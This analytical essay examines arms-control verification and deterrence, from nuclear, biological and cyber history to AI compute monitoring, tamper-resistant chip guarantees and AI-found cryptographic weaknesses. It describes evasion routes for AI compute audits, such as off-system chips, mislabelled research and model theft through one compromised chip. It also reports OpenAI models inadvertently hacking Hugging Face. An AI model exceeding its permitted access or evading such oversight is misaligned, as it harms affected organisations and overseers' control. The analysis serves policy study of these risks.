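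Faster detection makes a deal easier to sustain. If the same cost and chance of success are spread evenly over twelve months, and the watcher has a new chance to detect cheating each month, a deal at G = 7 needs only about a 10 per cent chance of detection per month. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods for this reason, and conclude that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, some level of it would support a deal however large the prize. A state caught as soon as it begins to arm is no better off than if it had armed without a deal, so both states might as well save the expense. But this requires almost immediate detection, which is a demanding standard if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

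The formula also explains why a ban can be harder to verify than a ceiling. A ban needs closer monitoring because one hidden bomb matters far more when both states are supposed to have none than when each is allowed a hundred.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. The same governments failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

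### What inspections add and what they expose

Inspections raise the chance of detecting a violation, but inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and it was relying on other countries not knowing. If France had learned of the shortages, it might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

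Iraq had more to fear from inspections because they could reveal how Saddam Hussein was protected. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to conceal a programme, and to question the security office that had run the concealment. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to the palaces and the security office, and senior American officials took that as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

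Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to establish, because an American government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded anyway. Their account of why he resisted inspections is more convincing, since it explains why a state with no weapons to hide behaved as if it had them.

The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way to make inspections less revealing. In early 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, Washington proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials then realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see their stealth technology and radar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 settled for much narrower access. However, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers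 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could tell them apart using a detector that picked up neutrons from the warheads without revealing how the missiles worked.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

This kind of narrow check is much easier for some technologies than for others. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains why using two dimensions from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see.

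| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How deeply is it built in? | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Yes | Little | Limits, first checked by satellite and later by inspectors too |
| Production of nuclear material | Not from outside | Little | Civilian use under intrusive inspection |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Deeply, through medicine and industry | A ban without an inspectorate |
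| Cyber tools | Rarely | Deeply | No treaty limiting the tools |

Nuclear material can be inspected even though it has both civilian and military uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But most countries keep their nuclear plants separate from the rest of their armed forces and industry, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

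Biological and cyber weapons are hard to verify on both dimensions. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and which sits in a building full of a company's trade secrets. A program that tests a country's own networks for weaknesses may also be usable for breaking into someone else's. An inspector with enough access to search for such programs would learn much about what the network was for and how to attack it.

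### The nuclear record

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

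American opponents of a complete test ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about rock, construction and other signs that might reveal the test. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Better science could narrow this disagreement, but it couldn't settle how much risk was acceptable.

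Missile limits became easier to verify within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements, which each side verified with its own satellites instead of inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The missiles had also become easier to recognise, which further reduced the need for inspectors. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the missile force, but by the early 1970s most missiles were in silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres.

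Satellite images show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they chose, while covers hid the warheads' design.

This arrangement worked for about nine years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspection methods still worked, but the two governments had stopped cooperating. Unlike satellite monitoring, inspections depend on the host's consent.

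### The biological record

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat secretly developed biological weapons and prepared to mass-produce them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

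Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, beginning with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Coe and Vaynman note that most of Iraq's biological programme likewise stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A state can hardly plan its security around the chance that someone will defect.

Secrecy on one side also fed suspicion on the other. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme as well, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The treaty did not reassure him, and he changed his mind only after touring former American sites in 1991, nearly two decades after it was signed.

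Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and thinks the nature of the technology made them harder to settle. Drug companies had good reason to worry that inspectors might see valuable processes and still be unable to prove a plant innocent.

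### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

The chips in a large AI project are fairly easy to find because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The algorithms and the purpose of a particular computation are much harder to see. A finished model that its owner has not released may leave no visible trace.

In December 2026, for example, Anthropic published a chart with three internal models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was clearly ahead of the best one the company had released. Satellite images of Anthropic's data centres could not have revealed that lead.

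Where AI falls on the two dimensions therefore depends on what a rival wants to check. A data centre is large and hard to move, like a missile silo, while the software inside it is more like a cyber tool. Daley warns that even the data centre is sensitive to inspect, because the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of one training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

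Inspectors also lack a simple instrument for checking AI. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI verification with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept about what a model might do.

AI companies already face the trade-off between transparency and security with one another, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's decision to publish its pretraining data would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Governments that regard each other as enemies will probably be less willing to share such information.

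### Monitoring compute

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI concentrate on compute, because chips are the part of a project that outsiders can count. Daley works through a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres keep records of chip use that they can't secretly alter.
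2. A joint technical body receives narrow reports drawn from these records and compares them with lists of known chips and other evidence.
3. If the figures don't match, the body asks for limited access to the site.
4. If it finds a serious breach, the other side takes steps agreed in advance, such as demanding more inspections or closing its market.

The timing of detection matters as much as its likelihood. A training run may take months, which gives a monitoring state time to notice it. But if that state finds out only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, it learns that it is behind too late to do much about it.

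The hardest part of the accounting is establishing what the chips were used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a method for companies that have agreed to slow down. Each company logs every job, recording the chips used, the time taken, who ran it, and details such as the code and data. It converts the different chips into a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes models more capable from all other work, such as serving customers. About every two weeks, it publishes the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second category, and an outside auditor checks them. In one hypothetical example, the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable falls from 66 per cent before a slowdown to 20 per cent during it.

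Dean and Larsen say that this basic version would not withstand determined cheating, because a company could use chips outside the system or mislabel capability research. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. That estimate is for a company under audit, and a government that controlled the auditor, the courts and the power station would be harder to check.

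### Guarantees built into chips

Another approach would build verification into the chips. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. The processor could confirm, for example, that the chip had not taken part in a training run above a limit. It could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Cryptography would let it prove a statement without revealing the code or data.

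Both sides would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, with a justification for every choice, so that neither side could hide a weakness for its own spies to use. If they couldn't work together, each side could build its own guarantee processor, and every chip would carry both and lock itself whenever the processors' outputs differed. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say this might raise the cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

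International staff would then watch the factories, and a registry would track chips from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would take apart a random sample, perhaps one chip in every thousand. If they always recognise a compromised chip, their chance of catching at least one of n compromised chips is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
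| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a state that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but it would do almost nothing to stop model theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the thief could then run it on chips without a guarantee processor.

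Unregulated chips are a problem for the whole scheme because its guarantees would cover only the chips in the system. States would have to declare the unregulated chips they already owned, and each state would still depend on its intelligence agencies to find undeclared factories and stockpiles.

Parts of this technology already exist. Companies use security chips and tamper-resistant casings to protect commercial secrets, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that ordinary commercial designs would withstand a hostile government. Daley cites an experiment that measured and reduced the information leaking from six narrow verification tasks. But he thinks it is still conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets across a whole country that was trying to deceive them.

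Joint testing of verification methods could begin before there is a treaty. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need a much faster version of this, with tests that experts revise as the technology changes.

### What efficiency gains do to a threshold

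A limit on compute restricts capability less over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The table applies Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual efficiency gain to a model that needs 10^26 operations today, and shows how many Nvidia H100 chips could train it in 90 days. It assumes each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

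| Time from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

The data centre in the first row would be hard to hide from a competent intelligence agency, while the one in the last row could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Small accounting errors also become more serious. A 6 per cent error in the records of a company with a million chips leaves 60,000 chips unaccounted for, already nearly twice the number in the first row.

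California's frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which may already be out of date. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic had supported the law's threshold as a starting point, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now says it would miss some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

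Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only temporarily. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the gains would cancel the reduction in about 15 months. At 36-fold a year, they would cancel it in less than eight. A lower threshold would also cover more ordinary work, requiring more inspections and exposing more commercial secrets.

The day after Kaplan's statement, backslashN wrote on the LessWrong forum (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that the news was very bad for treaties that rely on compute verification. Some proposals would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that monitors could watch every data centre large enough to use them. If much smaller data centres are enough, publishing the algorithms helps secret projects. One commenter replied that a pause on AI development therefore could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

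Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. Kaplan had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that even with this year's better methods, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models, at least for now.

Small secret projects may also gain less from new algorithms than the table implies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. The runs in the table are much closer in size than these, so the effect would probably slow the shrinkage without stopping it.

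Daley still defends monitoring compute in the near term, because a large training run is visible before the model is finished. He treats compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability. A model can also become more capable by computing for longer on each answer, which needs no new training run.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Better sensors and AI analysis should make cheating easier to detect, but Daley argues that they may leave less room for agreement. The software that spots a forbidden training run can also combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use to work out a laboratory's schedule. A rival can store the data and analyse it again with next year's model. A state that expects this will offer less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics of the deal in the rival state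 can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more worried about spying.

The INF Treaty is evidence that this is not inevitable. The neutron detector was a technical improvement that made agreement easier, because inspectors could use it to answer one question while learning little else. Daley accepts that design can help, and wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state see exactly what they collect and pass on. His argument applies most strongly to general-purpose analysis, which can reveal new information in old data.

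A state also can't avoid most of this exposure by refusing to sign, because its rival will study satellite images and job advertisements in any case. A deal adds only the exposure that comes from its own reports, and a rival that already sees a lot from outside may need to ask for less. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that better analysis helps if it raises the chance of catching a cheat by more than it raises the value of what inspectors see by accident, but nobody has measured this for AI.

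Vaynman's history of arms control also suggests that uncertainty can sometimes help rivals reach agreement. Rivals who are sure the other side will cheat won't sign an agreement. Political upheaval can make them less sure, and a deal with intrusive monitoring may then be worth the risk. In 1987 American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were trying to interpret President Reagan's troubles at home. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the INF Treaty.

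The outlook is worse if hiding improves faster than detection. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examine this possibility for secret nuclear weapons programmes, which AI might help to design and conceal. They define the cheat's advantage as its ability to hide minus the world's ability to detect, and start their simulations with illustrative values of 20 for hiding and 50 for detection. They argue that commercial demand improves general-purpose AI continuously, whereas governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, so detection could fall behind between crises.

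Even excellent monitoring works only if both governments want it. Daley assumes that Washington and Beijing would both value advance warning of each other's largest training runs, which is plausible if neither expects a short lead to last. But a government that thinks a few more months will make its lead permanent has reason to refuse, because the warning would give its rival time to respond.

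## Whether a capability can be shown without being lost

A state that hides a weapon well enough to defeat inspectors also hides it from the rivals it might want to deter. A threat works only if the other side knows about the weapon, believes its owner could use it, and can roughly predict the damage. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions easily because knowing about them does little to protect their targets, whereas some other weapons work best against a victim who doesn't expect them.

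Suppose a rival would gain G from attacking. It puts the chance that the defender can retaliate at b and expects retaliation to do damage D, so the threat deters if bD > G. Showing the weapon raises b from b₀ to b₁, but it also gives the rival time to prepare, which averts a share m of the damage. Showing the weapon strengthens the threat only if

b₁(1 − m) > b₀

The table uses invented values: 0.1 for b₀, 0.9 for b₁ and 100 for D.

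| Share of the damage a forewarned rival can avert | Expected damage if the weapon stays secret | Expected damage if the owner shows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 10 | 45 |
| 95% | 10 | 4.5 |

If the attack is worth 20 to the rival, the secret weapon does not deter the rival. Revealing the weapon would deter the rival in the first two rows, but in the third it would make the threat even weaker.

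### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons belong in the first row. States have set off more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, and none of those tests made a city easier to defend. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that showing the weapons openly mattered at least as much to deterrence as their destructive power. Soviet leaders were secretive about most things, but they paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. Gartzke and Lindsay also argue that wars often begin because two states disagree about who would win. A visible arsenal can settle that disagreement in advance, sparing both states the heavy losses of settling it by fighting.

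Nuclear states keep some secrets, above all the positions of their submarines, but they can show what their weapons can do without giving those secrets away. A government can announce how many missiles a submarine carries without revealing where it is.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argues that biological weapons still make a poor deterrent, partly because their effects are delayed and hard to predict. The weapons may also infect the user's own forces. An aggressor can wait for a good moment to attack, but a retaliating state may not be able to choose when or where to strike. Testing can't remove much of this uncertainty, because a realistic test would need human victims.

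Unpredictable retaliation can fail to deter even when the average damage is high. A weapon with an even chance of doing 200 units of damage or none does the same average damage as one that always does 100. But it leaves an attacker a 50 per cent chance of escaping unharmed, which may be enough for one who is willing to gamble.

Koblentz also objects that defences exist. A government that knows what to expect can stockpile vaccines and treatments and prepare its hospitals, so states with biological weapons have good reason to hide them. North Korea reportedly behaved more aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response, but Washington did not know about them and responded forcefully.

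Iraq made a more dangerous version of the same mistake. During the 1991 Gulf War it kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The commanders in charge of them had authority to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995, so the policy could not have restrained either country, even though a broken communications link might have led to a launch.

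Koblentz disputes the political scientist Susan Martin's argument that biological weapons let even small states deter threats to their vital interests, including intervention by major powers. Martin expects the stabilising effect of these weapons to spread more widely than that of nuclear weapons because they are easier to acquire. Koblentz accepts that they might deter an attack with similar weapons or make a rival generally more cautious.

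Martin has a point that populations are hard to protect. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States began vaccinating people against smallpox. By late that year it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had hoped to reach. An enemy's threat to American cities would therefore have kept much of its force even after Washington knew about it. But Martin's argument depends on governments announcing their weapons, and the 1972 convention makes that difficult because a member state would be admitting a breach.

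When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Nixon administration said publicly that the weapons had unpredictable, uncontrollable consequences and little military use. Koblentz reports that officials had also concluded that the weapons were destructive and fairly easy to acquire, so an American programme might encourage others to copy it. The United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence and stood to lose if others gained a cheap alternative.

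Schelling later called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having". Koblentz thinks this generalises too much from one rich nuclear power, and the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own programme soon afterwards supports him. But a weapon that is useful for a surprise attack can still be of little use as a deterrent.

### Cyber weapons

Cyber weapons usually belong in the last row of the table, because an attack often depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Gartzke and Lindsay note that defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery. An unknown software flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once public.

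If a government threatens a cyber attack in enough detail to be convincing, the target can find and fix the vulnerability, but a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not have warned Washington what its fleet could do without prompting the Americans to disperse their ships.

Exceptions arise when repair is slow or expensive. Ransomware gangs can reveal themselves because they have already locked the victim's files, and paying may cost less than rebuilding the system. A state could also reveal hardware it had planted in a rival's systems and demand a concession, if the rival could not remove the hardware before the crisis ended. The rival could still go back on the deal after removing it.

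### Secret access to nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous use of a cyber weapon would be against the networks that control another state's nuclear forces. Suppose a weaker state would back down in a crisis if it thought its missiles had less than an even chance of launching. It believes the chance is 90 per cent, but a stronger state has secretly broken into the network and cut the real chance to 5 per cent. Neither state backs down, because the weaker one trusts its missiles and the stronger one knows they probably won't work.

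The stronger state could end the standoff by revealing what it has done, but the weaker state would then try to repair its network. Secret access therefore helps a state that means to fight, but it can't warn a rival that ought to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay set out how the result depends on what the target discovers:

| What the target finds | If the attacker has access | If the attacker has no access |
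|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War becomes more likely, because the target trusts a deterrent that no longer works | Deterrence holds |
| An intrusion that it can't remove | It may give way, or fire while it still can | The attacker's bluff may work, or the target may fire |
| An intrusion that it removes, or thinks it has removed | Its deterrent works again, but it now distrusts the attacker more | It distrusts the attacker over a false alarm |

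An American programme called CANOPY WING appears to be a Cold War precedent. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. Such a plan could probably have worked only once, so it would have made sense only alongside a strike on the Soviet weapons themselves.

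In practice, this kind of access may rarely be good enough to act on. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". An attacker that has never rehearsed on the real network should also doubt its estimate that only 5 per cent of the target's launches would succeed. If it does doubt the estimate, the target's missiles still deter it.

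The danger is greatest when the attacker is overconfident or the target has few weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 wargame study, also stresses the role of confidence and "perhaps-misplaced certainty", as well as fear. The evidence does not establish how often any of this would lead to war. The roundtable *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes the field's ideas about the subject as full of contradictions.

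### A reputation for skill

A state may be able to deter without revealing any particular exploit if others already think it is good at hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such a reputation can discourage serious challenges. They think the United States probably gained some of this benefit when Stuxnet became public and when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance. The US government had not wanted either disclosure, and with each it lost methods that had taken years to develop.

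Reputation has worked for other secret weapons too. Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons or openly tested one, but its rivals plan as if it has them. During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviets know that it could sink their missile submarines but kept the most important details secret.

A reputation discourages conflict in general better than it deters a specific act. A government that fears American hackers may avoid starting a contest with them. But if it is considering blockading an island, it can't tell what would happen to its power grid, so it can't weigh that damage against what it hopes to gain. Israel's rivals can make that comparison much more easily because the effects of nuclear weapons are well known.

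### What AI developers can show

AI developers can easily build a reputation of this kind through public tests. Anthropic and researchers at three universities built CryptanalysisBench, which lets anyone measure how well a model attacks a range of ciphers. A high score is evidence of skill but does not reveal a vulnerability in any system in use. Developers can also announce a result. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first.

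A rival can check claims about a released model by using it, but then the rival has the capability too. If the model is unreleased, the rival has to rely on the developer's word. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to impress investors. Even an honestly reported score does not show a government which of its own networks the model could break into.

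Publishing a working attack is much stronger proof. Digital signatures confirm that a message or website is genuine, and HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a new American standard. It had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 28 July 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher and at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

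Anthropic released demonstration code with the paper. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such a result is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Anthropic had proved its model's skill beyond reasonable doubt, but the attack was now useless as a weapon. This was a small loss, since nobody was using HAWK.

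### The December 2026 announcement

Weaknesses in cryptography already in use are harder to disclose. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

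A rival government could be fairly sure that the companies had found something, because they had reported it to Washington and were both moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Such expensive steps would be unlikely if the discovery were invented. They also make it less likely that Washington was luring rivals towards standards it could secretly break, since it was moving its own secrets to them.

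Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "new" and "valid". But Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels and would not identify the algorithms either. A suspicious rival would give the centre's endorsement some weight, but less than a result its own cryptographers could check.

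A rival can learn much less from the announcement about how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected cryptography completely or only make it less secure. Suppose a rival thinks a theoretical weakness and a practical break are equally likely, and that Washington would urge a rapid switch in 90 per cent of cases for the first and 95 per cent for the second. Hearing the announcement should then raise its estimate of a practical break only from 50 to 51 per cent. The assurance that there is no immediate threat doesn't help much either, because the companies consulted the US government about what to disclose, and a government that could read its rivals' messages would want to reassure them.

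The announcement would make a poor threat, and the companies did not present it as one. They told everyone, including America's rivals, to move to safer cryptography, which shortens the time in which any government could exploit the weaknesses. They seem to have accepted this because they expected others to make the same discovery before long, and they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

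A state that wanted to prove it could break a widely used cryptographic system could do so with less risk of losing the capability than with most cyber weapons. Its rival could create a test key pair, and the state could return the private key without explaining how it found it. The rival would then know which system to abandon, but replacing cryptography nationwide takes years, whereas defenders patched the flaws behind Stuxnet in weeks. Messages the state had already intercepted would stay readable even after the switch. The capability would therefore remain useful for some time after being shown, though more for spying than for threatening unacceptable damage.

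### What developers don't know, and what rivals learn

Developers can't fully predict what their own models can do. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, it found an attack on a weakened form of the cipher that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it would have badly underestimated the model. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

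Models can also do things that nobody intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Incidents like this may make a developer's government look more dangerous, but they don't make its threats more effective. A rival has reason to hold back only if it expects to be left alone in return, and a government can't promise that if it doesn't fully control its models.

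Even a vague announcement can help rivals reproduce a discovery. Suppose each search for a weakness costs $100,000, about what Anthropic spent on HAWK. A laboratory that gives each search a 1 per cent chance of success expects to spend $10 million per discovery. If it learns that a weakness exists and raises its estimate to 25 per cent, the expected cost falls to $400,000. Similarly, within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin had put the Soviet atomic bomb project under a powerful new committee.

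The AES experiment suggests that AI makes this problem worse, since Claude succeeded only after a researcher pushed it to treat the task as solvable. The December announcement gives any laboratory grounds to push its own models the same way. It also disclosed that two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the search isn't extraordinarily hard. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and the dates might have shown rivals how capable a model they would need.

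## Whether an attacker can be identified

A state that has shown it can retaliate still has to know whom to retaliate against. The penalty an attacker can expect is

expected penalty = p × r × C

where p is the chance that the victim identifies it, r is the chance that the victim then responds, and C is the cost of that response to the attacker. As before, the threat deters only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The table uses invented values.

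| Threat | Chance of identification | Chance of a response | Cost of the response | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5% | 40% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Mild | 90% | 80% | 50 | 36 |

An attacker who stood to gain 25 would attack under the severe threat but not under the mild one, although the severe penalty is 20 times as large. Doubling the severe penalty to 2,000 would help only if the victim remained as willing to carry it out. If the chance of a response fell to 20 per cent, the expected penalty would still be 20.

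The victim must also notice the attack. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three errors: missing an attack, seeing one that never happened, and blaming the wrong party. Stuxnet is an example of a missed attack. For more than a year, Iranian engineers attributed their centrifuge failures to faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by Iranians.

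### The cost of blaming the wrong state

Suppose a victim gains B by punishing the real attacker and loses W by punishing an innocent state. It should respond only if its confidence in the identification is above W / (B + W). If B is 1, sanctions with a W of 1 require 50 per cent confidence, a missile strike with a W of 9 requires 90 per cent, and a nuclear strike with a W of 99 requires 99 per cent. This is one reason a victim is less likely to carry out a severe threat when the evidence is doubtful.

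The United States came close to such a mistake in 1998, while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Hackers were taking sensitive data from American military networks, and the intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A state's confidence about who attacked it also depends on how often each suspect attacks. Suppose the evidence from an intrusion fits State B four times as well as State A. If the two usually attack equally often, the victim should be 80 per cent sure that B did it. If A becomes four times as active, the victim should be only 50 per cent sure on the same evidence. B can now attack at less risk, so it has reason to attack more, which makes A look less suspicious. Baliga and colleagues conclude that one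 state's aggression encourages all the others. Baliga told Kellogg Insight, in an interview for *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, that if the United States comes to expect Russian attacks, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

Some attackers make their attacks look like someone else's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

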